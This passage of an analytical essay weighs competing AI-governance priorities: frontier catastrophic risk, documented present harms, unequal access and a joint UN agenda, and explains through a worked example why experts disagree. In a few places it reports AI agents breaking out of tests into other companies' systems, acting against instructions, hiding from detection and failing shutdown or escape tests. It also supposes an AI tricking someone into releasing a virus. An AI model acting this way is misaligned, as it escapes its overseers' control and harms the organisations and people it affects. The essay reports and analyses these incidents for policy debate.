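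The best evidence for this position is that AI agents have already broken out of tests and into other companies' systems. Bengio told the Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. The position is weaker on how such incidents would lead to a catastrophe. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a much smarter AI tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that such an attempt would probably fail because making a virus requires exactly the right sequence, temperature and order of steps.

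Xing's objection weakens the case for expecting extinction more than it weakens Bengio's and Amodei's proposals. A bank, for example, would benefit from a warning about a rogue AI agent even if no AI could wipe out humanity.

### Present harms first

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the way people argue for catastrophic risk. She told Scripps News that with scientific claims, "you need to be able to prove or disprove them." Her colleague Amba Kak had asked governments at Bletchley to deal with systems already on the market. Together, their arguments imply that governments should act first on harms that investigators can document and trace to a cause.

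The evidence for present harms is strong because it comes from actual cases. An investigator can obtain a welfare agency's records, count the claimants a program wrongly rejected, and check whether a correction helped. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in a comparable way. The surveys also show that worry about disinformation and discrimination extends well beyond campaign groups.

Defenders of frontier work can reply that Khlaaf's standard would sometimes make governments wait too long, since nobody would be left to act once a forecast of extinction was proved right. But people can test the smaller claims such a forecast depends on, such as whether an agent obeys a shutdown command or can escape a sealed network. Agents failed some real tests of this kind in 2026, though that doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

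Another reply is that a country can ban biased loan software on its own, so present harms could deserve most of a parliament's time but less of a summit's. This was roughly the British government's view in 2023. The argument is weaker for harms that cross borders, such as deepfakes made in one country to deceive people in another, or the exploitation of data workers who could lose their jobs to a cheaper country if their own raised standards.

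### Development and access first

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, sees unequal access to AI as a danger in itself. Although OpenAI's agents had targeted his company in July, he told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI". According to Xinhua, he meant that attackers may be better equipped than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries are far ahead of the rest. He wanted wider use of open-source tools to spread both AI's capabilities and control over it.

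Delangue speaks for an American company, not for a developing country, and his proposal covers less than governments such as India's want. But figures from the UN AI Advisory Body support his point about countries. In 2024 the body examined seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. Those 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 countries and no member of the Western group. The body also cites an analysis in which only 10% of grants for AI projects that serve the Sustainable Development Goals went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries.

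Open tools would let a hospital in Nairobi search its network for intruders on its own machines, without sending patients' data abroad. But intruders can download the same tools. Defenders gain from equal access only if they can use the tools at least as well as attackers, and a hospital without security staff probably can't. Those who put access first therefore need to include training as well as software. Hugging Face earns money from hosting open models, so Delangue has a business interest in this remedy, much as Amodei may gain from rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than a small competitor.

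Delangue did not dismiss frontier risk. He called for stronger global standards on disclosing incidents and suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did. Although the speakers disagreed about which danger was largest, Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked the Council for incident reporting as a first measure.

### A joint agenda

The UN AI Advisory Body wanted governments to start by asking who could get hurt, where, and who should be accountable, instead of starting from a list of risks. Its members considered a complete list for all time "a fool's errand." A child using an AI tutor at school, for example, might get wrong answers in her own language, lose her private data in a cyberattack, or become attached to a system that manipulates her. Officials who start from frontier risk might look only at the cyberattack, while starting with the child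 gives them reason to deal with all three problems.

The Advisory Body included Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on existential risk; Abeba Birhane, a prominent critic of AI hype; and Alondra Nelson. Their report was a majority consensus, so not every member endorsed every point. Still, members with opposite concerns produced a single report that recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a network for building capacity and a global fund.

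A different argument for a joint agenda is that small harms can add up to a large one. David Krueger, head of the non-profit Evitable, says people are delegating more and more decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war. In *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he warns that "we are handing over more and more power to it" as AI automates the economy. On this view, a welfare office that no longer knows how to overrule its software has given up a little human control. If armies, banks and courts did the same, people could lose control even if no single model escaped. A right to human review would then both protect today's claimants and make that outcome less likely.

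The surveys support a joint agenda in one respect, since most experts in the UN poll were concerned about 12 of the 14 areas. But a foreign ministry with few negotiators still has to decide where to send them, and knowing that the issues are connected doesn't help it choose. The Advisory Body's approach works best for measures that serve several aims, such as incident reporting. It offers less guidance when a government must choose between buying computers for universities and testing a frontier model.

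### Why experts disagree

Two people can agree on every fact and still rank priorities differently. Suppose Leila and Marco advise a ministry with one team of negotiators, which could work on a treaty for testing frontier models or on an agreement for checking medical software. Both advisers accept these invented estimates for the next ten years:

- There is a 1% chance that a frontier model causes an accident that kills a million people, and the treaty would lower it to 0.9%.
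- Faulty medical software will kill 2,000 people, and the agreement would save 600 of them.

Leila multiplies the reduction in risk by the number of lives. A 0.1% chance of saving a million people saves 1,000 lives on average, so she chooses the treaty. Marco chooses the software agreement because it will almost certainly save 600 people, whereas the treaty has a 99.9% chance of saving nobody. They disagree about how much weight to give an unlikely disaster, and more data would not settle that.

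Real experts also disagree about the estimates, especially about how fast AI will improve. If the treaty removes a tenth of the risk, whatever the size of that risk, it is the better choice by Leila's calculation only when the chance of an accident is above 0.6%. An expert who expects slow progress might estimate a lower chance and side with Marco, while reasoning the same way as Leila.

Forecasts of AI progress differ by years. In a survey that began in April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The typical expert said 2030, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) said 2028 and the public said 2037, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

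Small changes in a question's wording can move a forecast by decades. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey thought there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098, as Portfolio reports. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date should not be much later than the first. A government would be unwise to base its priorities on either date alone.

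Some of the disagreement may reflect what experts have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. They may underrate the danger because they do not know the arguments. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so familiarity with the arguments does not show that they are sound.

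Trust in companies affects which remedy experts prefer. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow its pace, and Altman agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about one half, thought this was not enough. He said the companies overstated the extent to which the danger was purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. If he is right, a company's call for a global agreement can also serve as a reason to carry on until one exists. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

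If only one company stopped developing AI, it would remove only its own contribution to the danger. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no single company or country can solve the problem in isolation, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Maria Ressa of the UN Scientific Panel told UN News that "not one country can actually deal with this technology on its own". Governments are less united. Security Council members differed at a 2025 meeting on whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national frameworks, according to CADE.

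Someone who thinks states can solve a problem alone may even reverse their ranking of priorities. If Marco's own health regulator could save 500 of the 600 patients, an international agreement on medical software would save only 100 more. He might then assign the negotiators to the frontier treaty and leave the software to parliament, although he still considers faulty software the more certain danger. His government's foreign policy would then resemble Leila's, though their domestic policies would differ.

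### Did 2026 change anyone's mind?

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, is the clearest example of someone whose view shifted. In September he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Christiano had already worked on the problem for years, and seems to have changed his mind only about how soon loss of control could happen.

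Other warnings that autumn are weaker evidence of a change. Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon already worked on advanced AI at Anthropic, and both described their fears as common among their colleagues. They may have become more willing to say in public what they had long believed. According to Common Dreams, Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models was low, so his estimate of more than 10% concerned systems that companies had not yet built.

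The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI laboratories, including Irving and Phuong. Several spoke openly about extinction. But Palisade had approached people through its own contacts and acknowledged that safety staff were over-represented, according to SMARTmania.

Khlaaf and Xing remained unconvinced after the summer's break-ins. Even Delangue warned the Security Council against fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery. He wanted more transparency because of the incidents, but he was not persuaded that a few companies should keep powerful models to themselves.

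The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. But most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, and 48.5% expected its long-term effect on humanity to be good. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a survey, possibly the same one, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

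The Cybernews survey had only 103 respondents and no earlier round for comparison, so it cannot show whether researchers changed their minds. The preference for slower development looks more common in it than the 34% that AI Impacts found in December 2024, but the two surveys used different samples and questions.

Concern had also begun to grow before the break-ins. Portfolio reports that in the AI Impacts surveys, the median estimate of the chance of an irreversible catastrophe rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in late 2024. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double without a large change in opinion. If AI Impacts asked researchers the same question again, the answers would better indicate whether the incidents of 2026 changed the views of more than a few prominent people.
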